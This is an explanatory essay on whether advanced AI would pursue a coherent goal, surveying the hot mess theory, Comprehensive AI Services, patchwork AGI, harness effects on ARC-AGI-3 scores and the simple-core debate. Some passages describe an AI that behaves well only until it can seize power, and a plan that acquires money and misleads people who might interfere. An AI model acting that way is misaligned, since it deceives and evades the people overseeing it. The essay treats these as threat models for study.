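Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be". He thought the usual story of an AI catastrophe depended on an unstated assumption that a superintelligence would be "supercoherent", meaning far more consistent than any human or human institution.

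His first reason for doubting this was that humans constantly sabotage themselves. He also observed that when the language models of the time misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing a clear rival goal. They did something badly thought out, and slightly rewording the request could change what they did. Finally, serving only one goal severely constrains a system, and he expected this constraint to become harder to satisfy as the system grew more complex.

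Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one who had helped make the lists, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each person. Nobody ranked both qualities, so nobody could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about the other.

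The results matched Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to get lower coherence rankings from the other group. At the same rated intelligence, machine-learning models were rated far less coherent than living creatures. He suggested that evolution might explain this gap, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. If so, this counts somewhat against his theory, because companies that keep only the AIs that get results might push them towards coherence in a similar way.

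### What the rankings can show

The rankings record impressions. The six people who ranked coherence often disagreed, while the five who ranked intelligence mostly agreed. The wording of the coherence question probably caused some of the disagreement. Sohl-Dickstein phrased it in three ways that he meant to be equivalent: how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and to what extent the entity was not "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

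The survey's wordings may be at least two different questions. He and several colleagues returned to the theory in Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), *The Hot Mess of AI*, which measures how much AI models' errors vary between attempts. The argument over that paper brought the survey up again. A commenter on the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* noted that the first two wordings suggest an agent that wants something specific and well defined. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The third wording is about parts that work against each other, and a company can have hundreds of aims without much conflict between its parts.

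Using separate groups doesn't solve this problem. A sea anemone does a few things with obvious purposes, while a crow does many things. That variety could make the crow look clever to one group and hard to explain to the other, even if crows are just as coherent as anemones. Sohl-Dickstein raised this possibility himself, using the same two animals, and called the survey a pilot. The survey is reasonable evidence that researchers find cleverer things harder to describe with one goal, but only weak evidence that cleverer things waste more of their effort. None of the 60 entities was superintelligent, and he allowed that the trend might reverse once an entity was intelligent enough to examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, which is what Soares predicts.

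Nor would a hot mess have to be weak. Sohl-Dickstein suggested a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

In a hypothetical example, a system with 100 units of capability applies half of them coherently, so its effective capability is 50. A second system has 1,000 units but applies only a fifth of them coherently, so its effective capability is 200. The second system is messier but four times as effective.

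*Notes on "the hot mess theory of AI misalignment"*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines giving the United States Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. Congress was among the least coherent organisations in the survey, but the reviewer thinks it would still effectively pursue useful intermediate goals, which for an AI might include acquiring resources. Carlsmith likewise warns that messy minds can seek power, citing humans as an example. He suspects that an AI may need a somewhat cleaner mind to behave well only until it can seize power. Such an AI has to be ready to drop its good habits when long-term calculation favours doing so, which is difficult if the habits are all it has.

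### How rare optimisers are

Hägele and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect incoherence. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, and a language model counts as one because each word it produces affects the next. Among all dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero", which means the probability of picking one at random is zero, just as a random point on a ruler has zero probability of being exactly 10 centimetres from the end. They conclude that making an AI act as an optimiser takes considerable effort, and that this gets harder as models grow and have more possible states and actions.

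A system with only two variables shows what this involves:

rate of change of x = −x + a·y

rate of change of y = −y + b·x

On the strictest reading, an optimiser always moves in the direction that reduces some fixed quantity fastest. This system does that only if *a* and *b* are exactly equal, and two random numbers never are. In a similar system with 1,000 variables, 499,500 pairs of numbers would have to match. A looser reading requires only that an optimiser keep getting closer to its target, which here is the point where x and y are both zero. This system does that whenever the sum of *a* and *b* is between −2 and 2. Rough optimisers of this kind also become scarce as the number of variables grows, but unlike perfect ones they don't have measure zero, and a superintelligence could be dangerous without being perfect.

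*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a more basic objection, written by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, at the author's request. Systems that produce grammatical English have measure zero too, and so do systems that can do arithmetic. Developers build both, because training is not a random draw. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was correct and was the point, since people have to work hard for nearly every property they want in a system. That leaves a much weaker argument, which shows only that coherence will not appear by luck, and AI companies are already working hard on systems that can carry out long projects.

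In a footnote to his 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein gives a better reason for doubt, which is that training may not push towards any fixed objective. Evolution doesn't steadily increase any one quantity. A peacock's huge tail helps him outbreed other males, yet such tails can leave the species worse off. Sohl-Dickstein thinks reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is similar, because the system usually learns from out-of-date records of behaviour and often from several models that adjust to each other. Training like this could produce a capable mind with no single goal, though that doesn't settle what the mind would do once it could revise itself.

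### Useful agents without a consistent goal

It is also unclear how coherent AI companies will want their systems to be. Grace argued in 2021 that AI systems face pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that this pressure has a finite strength, which nobody has measured, and that useful machines may not need to be very goal-directed.

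Perfect maximising takes too much computation, so every real agent is at best what Grace calls a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards certain outcomes without taking every opportunity to bring them about. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a machine that keeps your room at 68°F by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Near the thermostat's end, she imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough rules, it could tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for a better way to tidy, and it would reorganise itself only if one of its rules happened to lead there. It could go round in circles and lose money forever, because it has no way to detect that it is doing so.

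Grace thinks commercial incentives push both toward and away from strong maximisers. Customers want a machine they can give an objective to, because it saves them from planning every step. But if strong maximisers do harm whenever their objective is slightly wrong, customers will see small versions of that harm long before any catastrophe, and will prefer something milder. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and makes forecasts, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour.

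She also doubts that an AI that tried to repair itself would always succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that most repairs would go better than this, but says she doesn't know.

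*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts that the first general AIs may be pseudo-agents, but argues that an AI that became superintelligent by modifying itself would not be one. Such an AI could make many changes very quickly, so one failed repair wouldn't matter. It would continue until it saw nothing left to fix, and people, who are less intelligent, wouldn't see anything either. The reply makes an exception for an economy in which many pseudo-agents gradually build their successors. There, demand for trustworthy and reliable products might shape the successors more than any pressure to be coherent.

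The reply doesn't allow for an AI that sees a fault and leaves it alone. A commenter on the hot mess dispute suggested that an intelligent agent may get more of what it wants by using its somewhat incoherent mind as it is than by working to fix it. Suppose internal conflict wastes a fifth of an AI's work, and removing the conflict would take a year in which the AI did nothing else. The AI would lose 0.8 of a year's full output and gain 0.2 in each later year, so it would need another four years to make up the loss. It would leave the conflict alone if it cared only about the next three years, but would fix it early if it had plans for the next few centuries. The commenter agreed that an AI with such long-term plans would fix it, at least if its goals had no natural limit. A tangle of goals is therefore most likely to last in an AI with short-term concerns, which is not the kind that worries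 Soares most.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) question whether abilities would even out as a mind improved. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goal and environment and no neutral way to weigh them against each other, so two about equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They think AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", which can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, even within a single field.

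Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. The two cite 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that humans can't see, even though a program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle seems to understand nothing. Humans have blind spots too, and our mistakes would look just as silly to a being immune to optical illusions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at apparently obvious tasks, and that such failures alone don't disprove great intelligence.

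This fits a tangled mechanism well, since a mind that relies on unfamiliar shortcuts should fail in unfamiliar places. But it is hardly evidence of inconsistent goals, because a program can make errors consistently, for example by mislabeling the same altered pictures every time.

They also think an AI with this uneven profile is much more likely than one that beats people at virtually every intellectual task. If so, AI might become extremely powerful without ever meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Whether a superintelligence can stay a kludge would then matter little in practice, because a powerful kludge would already exist.

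### Brittle rules in new situations

Carlsmith's own discussion contains the best argument against the lasting tangle. People want AIs that can do many different things and handle unforeseen obstacles. Explicit reasoning is good for this, while brittle local rules fail, as the bond trader would discover in the cryptocurrency market. Grace likewise concedes that she wouldn't expect her rule-following robot to find strange new routes to its goal or to pursue it reliably in novel circumstances.

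This is a serious concession for superintelligence, which has to outperform people at research, where the important problems are new. A commenter in the hot mess dispute imagined an AI that was excellent at everything except breaking a new problem down into problems it could already solve. It might be better than most people at most tasks, but it would get stuck whenever it needed a new solution. Finding one would require following a line of reasoning through many steps, which AI companies are deliberately training their systems to do.

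A superintelligence made only of reflexes is therefore very unlikely, but one that mixes reflexes with reasoning is still possible. Humans are such a mixture. Carlsmith credits them with a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine" that can take on almost any task, yet they still grab the cookies on reflex. When the bond trader moves to cryptocurrency, she has to reason slowly at first, but she gradually develops new rules of thumb and reasons less. A superintelligence could do this in thousands of fields, and its mechanism might become more tangled with each one.

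Inconsistent goals are harder to keep. A mathematician can work steadily on one proof for seven years while repeatedly failing to quit smoking, so consistency within a task doesn't require consistency in everything else. But longer tasks leave less room for changes of mind, and an AI that runs a thirty-year project can't reconsider its purpose every week. General reasoning also lets a mind notice the harm done by its own conflicts, which Grace's robot can't do. An AI flexible enough to be superintelligent could probably work out how to resolve them, and would have a reason to do so if it cared about anything far enough in the future.

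## The view that superintelligence will be many cooperating systems

The expectation that a superintelligence would repair its inconsistent goals assumes a single mind, which a collective superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, might not have. Some researchers expect superintelligence to arrive as a huge system of many AIs that each do a limited job and pass work to one another. They expect this system to provide every ability people want from a single superintelligent mind, and to do so earlier.

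### Comprehensive AI Services

The best-known version of this view is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Richard Ngo, who discussed its model of AI with Drexler at length, sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo recalls that Drexler advocated nanotechnology as a precise form of manufacturing, not as machines that copy themselves. Drexler's model of AI similarly replaces the self-improving mind with something more like an industry.

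This industry is made up of services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded resources. Drexler's main example is translation. A superintelligent translator might need to know more history, chemistry and psychology than any human, because the text could be about any of them. But it would only take in one text, put out another and stop. If developers trained it harder for quality and efficiency, it would spend its computation on translating, because any scheme for changing the world would be wasted effort. Drexler concludes that very broad knowledge doesn't require broad aims.

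The services become comprehensive because one of them develops new services. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to schedule its operating theatres and none exists. A development service would identify what the hospital needs, suggest designs, build and test a scheduler, and monitor it in use. The two systems would remain separate, each doing only its own task. Since the collection could fill any gap in this way, Drexler regards the "comprehensive" in his phrase as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

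The collection of systems could also improve itself without containing any self-improving agent. AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI gradually automates human tasks, it will automate research too. Better research tools would then produce better AI, including still better research tools. In 2019, programs were already searching for good network designs, although people still had to choose the range of designs to search.

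Drexler thinks a unified agent would add little to this. People want tasks done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and any technology that could build one agent with all the necessary skills could more easily build the services. The agent would need the same skills, as well as some way to coordinate them. He argues that it only looks simpler because picturing a single mind hides these parts.

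This is a good answer to the claim that a single mind is simpler, but it doesn't show that one would be harder to make, because training can produce a single mind without anyone having to work out what goes into it. Drexler himself expects that someone will build a unified agent unless others actively prevent it, and he warns that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

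### Matching tasks to services

A collection like this is useful only if each task reaches a service that can do it. Drexler suggests describing both tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, so that a program can look for the service nearest to the task. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (task · service) ÷ (length of task × length of service)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the first number stands for language and the second for images, a request to caption a photograph might be (0.6, 0.8). A translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.6, and an image recogniser at (0, 1) scores 0.8. The request goes to a captioning service at (0.7, 0.7), which scores 0.99. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector.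 Drexler cites a method, used by the retailer Alibaba to recommend products, that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds.

If no service is close enough, the request goes to a broader and slower one that can train a specialist for the job. If that also fails, it goes to an AI research service, which is broader and slower still.

Division of labour can also arise inside a single model. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. These "experts" all had the same design, but during training they specialised in different and sometimes peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. Drexler takes this as evidence that specialisation helps even when a task looks indivisible. However, the system is hard to classify as either a composite system or a tangled mechanism, because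 no person chose what each expert would do. Ngo thinks Drexler's model depends on services with specific, known tasks. If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the whole person would be a collection of services with all the dangers of an agent.

### Patchwork AGI

Drexler mostly describes services that somebody sets out to build. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers a network of agents that forms without anyone planning it. In its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in such a network, though no single agent is general. The network can do any task that humans routinely do, because agents send each task to whichever of them has the best skills or tools for it. If no agent can do a task alone, they split it up or work on it together.

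Their example is a report on a company's finances, which four agents produce together:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B for data, and B searches for market news and the company's filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines everything into a summary.

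None of the four could have produced the report alone, but they might lack tools rather than intelligence. One capable model with a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code might do the whole job. This would be a composite system only in the weaker sense of a model in a harness. The example shows how a network could gain an ability that its members lack, but not that a network is the best way to get it.

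Tomašev and colleagues expect networks mainly because of cost. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. As an invented example, suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks and a frontier model costs $1 per task. Specialized systems can do 900 of the tasks for 5 cents each, and a router, the program that assigns each task to a system, costs 1 cent per task. The firm then pays $10 for routing, $45 for the specialized systems and $100 for the frontier model to do the remaining tasks, a total of $155 instead of $1,000.

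They think the argument would still hold if frontier models became much cheaper, since specialists might still cost slightly less. Whether it does depends on the cost of routing. If the frontier model's price fell to 5 cents and the specialists cost 4, the firm would pay $51 with the router and $50 without it. Specialists would need more than a small advantage in price or quality.

Agents also need a way to find one another and exchange work. Shared protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent provide this, and Tomašev and colleagues think their spread may matter as much as the skills of individual agents. If connecting an agent to a business remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will come later. They compare this to the slow adoption of electricity and information technology, when firms had to reorganise before they saw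 much benefit. If the cost of connecting agents falls almost to zero, the network could become complex very quickly.

The change to a patchwork AGI could therefore be gradual, as agents add one skill after another, or sudden. It could be sudden if the network already had all the necessary skills, but they went unused until someone introduced an orchestrator that was good at dividing up the work. A patchwork AGI might also need no orchestrator if its agents could buy skills from each other in a market. Humans could be members too. Tomašev and colleagues still count the system as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it sets the objectives and gives people only narrow jobs, such as physical work.

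A network of AI systems might become superintelligent without anyone noticing. Laboratories can test a single model before releasing it, but a network has no release date to prompt such a test. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups manage, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether stable clusters of agents exchange unusually large amounts of information. If there is no clear threshold, the rate at which the groups' abilities grow may be more informative than any single test.

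A patchwork AGI is not yet a superintelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network's intelligence could keep growing as agents are added and interact more, given enough computing power. They also say AI agents have advantages over human organisations because they can communicate very quickly, may be copies of one model, and can all deal directly with one coordinator, which reduces the layers of management they need. These advantages would help less if discoveries are becoming harder to make.

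### Whether integrated agents would win

The usual objection is that integrated agents would outcompete collections of limited systems. People often conflate two versions of this argument, though they are objections to different claims.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about "tool AIs", which only give answers and leave people to act on them. One problem with tool AIs is that waiting for people slows the work down. Suppose a machine spends nine hours on a job and a person then spends one hour approving the result. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, and the person accounts for 92% of that time. Further improvements to the machine save almost no time, so the firm will want to remove the person. High-frequency traders have already had to keep most people out of their decisions for this reason.

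Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also decline to act, in which case it is just a tool. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

This argument is persuasive about tools but much weaker against a collection of agents. Drexler's services can act, and some of them exist to choose data or design experiments for others. The argument about declining to act can also be reversed. A collection can include the best integrated agent and give it every task, so the best collection should be at least as good as the best agent. Neither version shows which arrangement people will build, because both leave out the overhead of coordination.

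Ngo agrees with Drexler that AI services may replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. An AI could learn to imitate lawyers from court documents, for instance, without understanding law as they do. But he objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

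Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide is writing his comments on Drexler. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. Ngo allows that an AGI could have parts, but he claims that parts with roles and connections that humans can understand will do worse than parts that training has shaped freely. End-to-end training, in which one learning process shapes a system from input to output, was already beating designs made from separate hand-built stages.

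Drexler replies that general ability involves many different tasks, so there is no single path from input to output to train on. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little in common, and the manager of a chemical plant needs only part of what the chemists and engineers know. When tasks require the same ability, such as understanding language, one service can provide it to many others.

Developments since 2019 favour Ngo on one point. Drexler wrote that year that it was difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. OpenAI now sells one general model, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as state of the art in software engineering, science, cybersecurity and professional work. That is the company's own assessment, but the model clearly covers a range that Drexler expected to require many systems. It still depends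 on outside tools, and customers mostly give it limited tasks, so Drexler was closer to right about bounded services than about narrow components.

Both could be right at different times. People might first do each very hard task with a structured collection, because no single model is good enough, and switch to an integrated system once there is enough data and computing power. By then they would be using collections for something harder. The most capable system in the world would then usually be a collection, even though single models would later be able to do most of what it had achieved. Ngo expects unified agents to eventually take a permanent lead, because their internal structure would be more efficient and they would work harder at improving themselves.

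### Whether a collection would have a goal

Drexler's model would undermine Soares's prediction if a collection of systems could be superintelligent without an overall goal. Drexler argues that a system of rational agents need not behave like a single rational agent. Its members can compete or criticise each other's work, and each works only on its own task.

The difficulty with this view is in high-level planning. Suppose one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Each service's task is bounded, but if someone asks them to cure cancer, the plan may run for thirty years and include acquiring money or misleading people who might interfere. Neither service has a long-term goal, but together they pursue the one in the plan. A person who read the plan could reject it, which is harder to do when the goal is hidden inside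 a single mind. That protection is lost if the owner connects the planner directly to the executor to save time.

Ngo expects owners to do this. Once a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI recommends or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. It may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. So a collection could end up with one goal, much as Soares predicts, without any of its systems examining itself. But its owners would have chosen this, and they could give it limited jobs instead.

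### When a team beats its best member

A group is worth assembling only if it does better than its best member would alone, given the same resources. Suppose one AI solves 80 problems out of 100 and another solves 60, with 50 solved by both. That leaves 40 problems that only one of them solves, 30 by the first and 10 by the second. A coordinator that always recognised the right answer would get 90. One that picked at random on those 40 would average 70, which is worse than the first AI alone. The team is worthwhile only if the coordinator chooses correctly on more than 30 of the 40.

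"Advanced chess", in which humans play with computer assistance, shows how the benefit of working as a team can change over time. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, humans mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. Around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Humans now mostly help by preparing openings. The team was better than its best member only while the weaker member still had something to add and the team could tell when to follow that member's advice. But chess is a single narrow game, and a group of AIs with different strengths in many fields might remain useful for much longer.

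### One model in two harnesses

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the system built around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

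The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. During a game, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations so that the model can continue to use earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

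| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
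| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, the lowest effort setting beat the Standard harness's highest setting by 34 points and cost less. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used roughly half as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The effect also appeared in a model older than Astra. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and compacting conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

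The model itself also mattered a great deal. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra's best score was eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The technology site TNW and others had compared 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this, because only the older model's score came from the Standard harness.

These results support the idea that a system's ability depends on more than its central model. They aren't evidence that many agents outperform one, because the same single model played in both harnesses. If anything, they suggest a problem for loosely connected collections. The Standard harness makes the model pass information to its later self through written notes, roughly as separate agents would. The adapter lets it keep reasoning that people can't read, and it did far better. Ngo would predict this,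 since he expects connections that humans can understand to be a disadvantage. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the adapter also compacts conversations and ARC Prize did not report the effects of the two changes separately.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, one for handling guards that moved, and one for checking its predictions against what happened. This is a small version of Drexler's service for developing services. But one general model wrote all four programs, so the specialized programs depended on a central, integrated system.

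None of this establishes much about superintelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

### Errors over a hundred steps

Long projects put any collection under a different kind of strain. If agent C in the financial example misreads the revenue, agent D will analyse the wrong trend, and agent A will put it in the summary. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each goes right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is:

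0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that almost never fails at a step would therefore fail at nearly two projects out of three.

Now add a checker that catches nine mistakes out of ten and never rejects good work. When it catches one, the agent tries the step again. Of every 1,000 attempts, 990 are right, nine are wrong and caught, and one is wrong and gets through. The chance that an accepted step is right is 990/991, so the chance of success is:

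(990 ÷ 991)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

On average, the project needs only about one extra attempt, plus the checks themselves. Checking can therefore make a long chain of fallible agents fairly reliable. A single agent could also check its own work, so this advantage comes from checking and not necessarily from having many agents.

The calculation also assumes that the checker can recognise the mistakes. Suppose the checker is a copy of the agent it checks, and half of the agent's mistakes come from a blind spot they share. If the checker misses all of those and still catches nine out of ten of the rest, the chance of success falls to about 57%. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. Drexler would rather have independently developed systems review each other's work, which should catch more mistakes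 but makes cooperation somewhat harder.

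## Whether intelligence has a simple core or is an accumulation of parts

Drexler's collection of services makes most sense if ability is mainly a large stock of separate skills. If one learning method could pick up any skill it needed, people would have much less reason to build the services one by one. Whether a kludge can become superintelligent depends on the same question. If ability comes from accumulated parts, developers can keep adding parts to existing systems. If it depends on a method that today's systems lack, more patching won't be enough and a different design will have to replace them, whereas on Soares's account the kludge rebuilds itself.

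A "simple core" could mean a simple method of learning or a simple mind that learning produces. The program that trains a language model is fairly short, but the finished model contains billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. People who believe in a simple core mostly mean the learning method. Even if they are right, the first superintelligence could still have messy internal workings.

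### Byrnes's forecast

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that researchers will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models don't have. He thinks AI companies are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. One ability he says is missing is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He doesn't expect language models ever to do this, whatever their developers add to them, but some algorithm can, because people do it.

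In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader saw no important difference between an AI that learns a new job and one that does the research needed to train itself for that job. Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. People who expect language models to become AGI tend to describe a project that gathers emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or builds a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. No human restaurant owner has ever done either. Such a project may be slow or expensive, or even impossible if the right data doesn't exist.

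Byrnes attaches numbers to his forecast, though he calls most of them guesses:

- The new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.
- Once it does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which language models cross the same gap after millions of person-years.
- The method will go from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most.
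- Training a human-level system from scratch will need roughly one gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in 2022, using about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the last guess comes to about 2 × 10²². Another participant estimated very roughly that a human brain does 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, fifteen times as many, and thought that this much computing would cost about $200,000. Even at that price, thousands of organisations could afford the training once they knew the method.

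Byrnes expects so little further research because he thinks the hard part comes early. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, which quickly takes it to a useful level but gives it no obvious way past existing human knowledge. A system that didn't imitate would have to work out everything for itself. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it. Once the hard part was done, developers could improve the system in easy ways, such as making it larger or faster, or running many copies.

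Simple ideas can take a long time to find, so such a valuable method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare, but he points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. Statisticians were also confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

That answer also creates a difficulty for his forecast. In a long critical reply to the post, one commenter notes that the core of modern language models would fit into a guide of about 30 pages, yet developers needed many years of research to get from there to the present systems. The commenter expects early, inefficient versions of any new method to run on huge clusters of computers, probably in combination with language models, well before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. They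 also estimate that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. That gap is small for a Go program but could be large for a system already using a whole data centre.

The evidence for a simple core is therefore much stronger than the evidence for 0 to 30 person-years. A method could be simple to describe and still need a lot of tuning to work well.

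### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks language models are the wrong path. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that learns how the world works largely by watching it and then plans by predicting the results of its own actions. He thinks the system should predict in abstract terms. If it watches a car approach a junction, it should predict whether the car will turn and ignore how the leaves will move. A language model instead predicts text one piece at a time.

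LeCun has also compared how much data children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If both eyes together send the brain 20 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model in early 2024. However, much of what a child sees is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent. So although text leaves a lot out, the comparison doesn't show that a mind needs the missing data.

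LeCun and Byrnes agree more about which approaches won't work than about which will. LeCun's design has six modules, including a world model, a short-term memory and a part that chooses actions. An AI built this way would be a composite system, though a much tidier one than a language model surrounded by tools.

### Hanson and Tomasik on accumulated content

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is the book version of an argument that the two began on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself until it far surpassed everything around it, which he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes him as expecting this to take weeks or hours, not years. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought a system's ability depends mostly on how much useful content it has accumulated, and that no small project could collect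 enough of it alone.

In his nine years working in AI, Hanson never saw one reasonable choice of architecture (a system's overall design, as opposed to what it has learned) do hugely better than another. Getting many details right mattered more. He argued that a project could learn much better than its rivals only by being better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

Brian Tomasik makes a similar case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). In his experience, the data matters more than the algorithm that learns from it. Google's search engine is so good partly because it has enough users that its records include even rare searches and spelling mistakes, and a competitor with a better algorithm would still lack those records.

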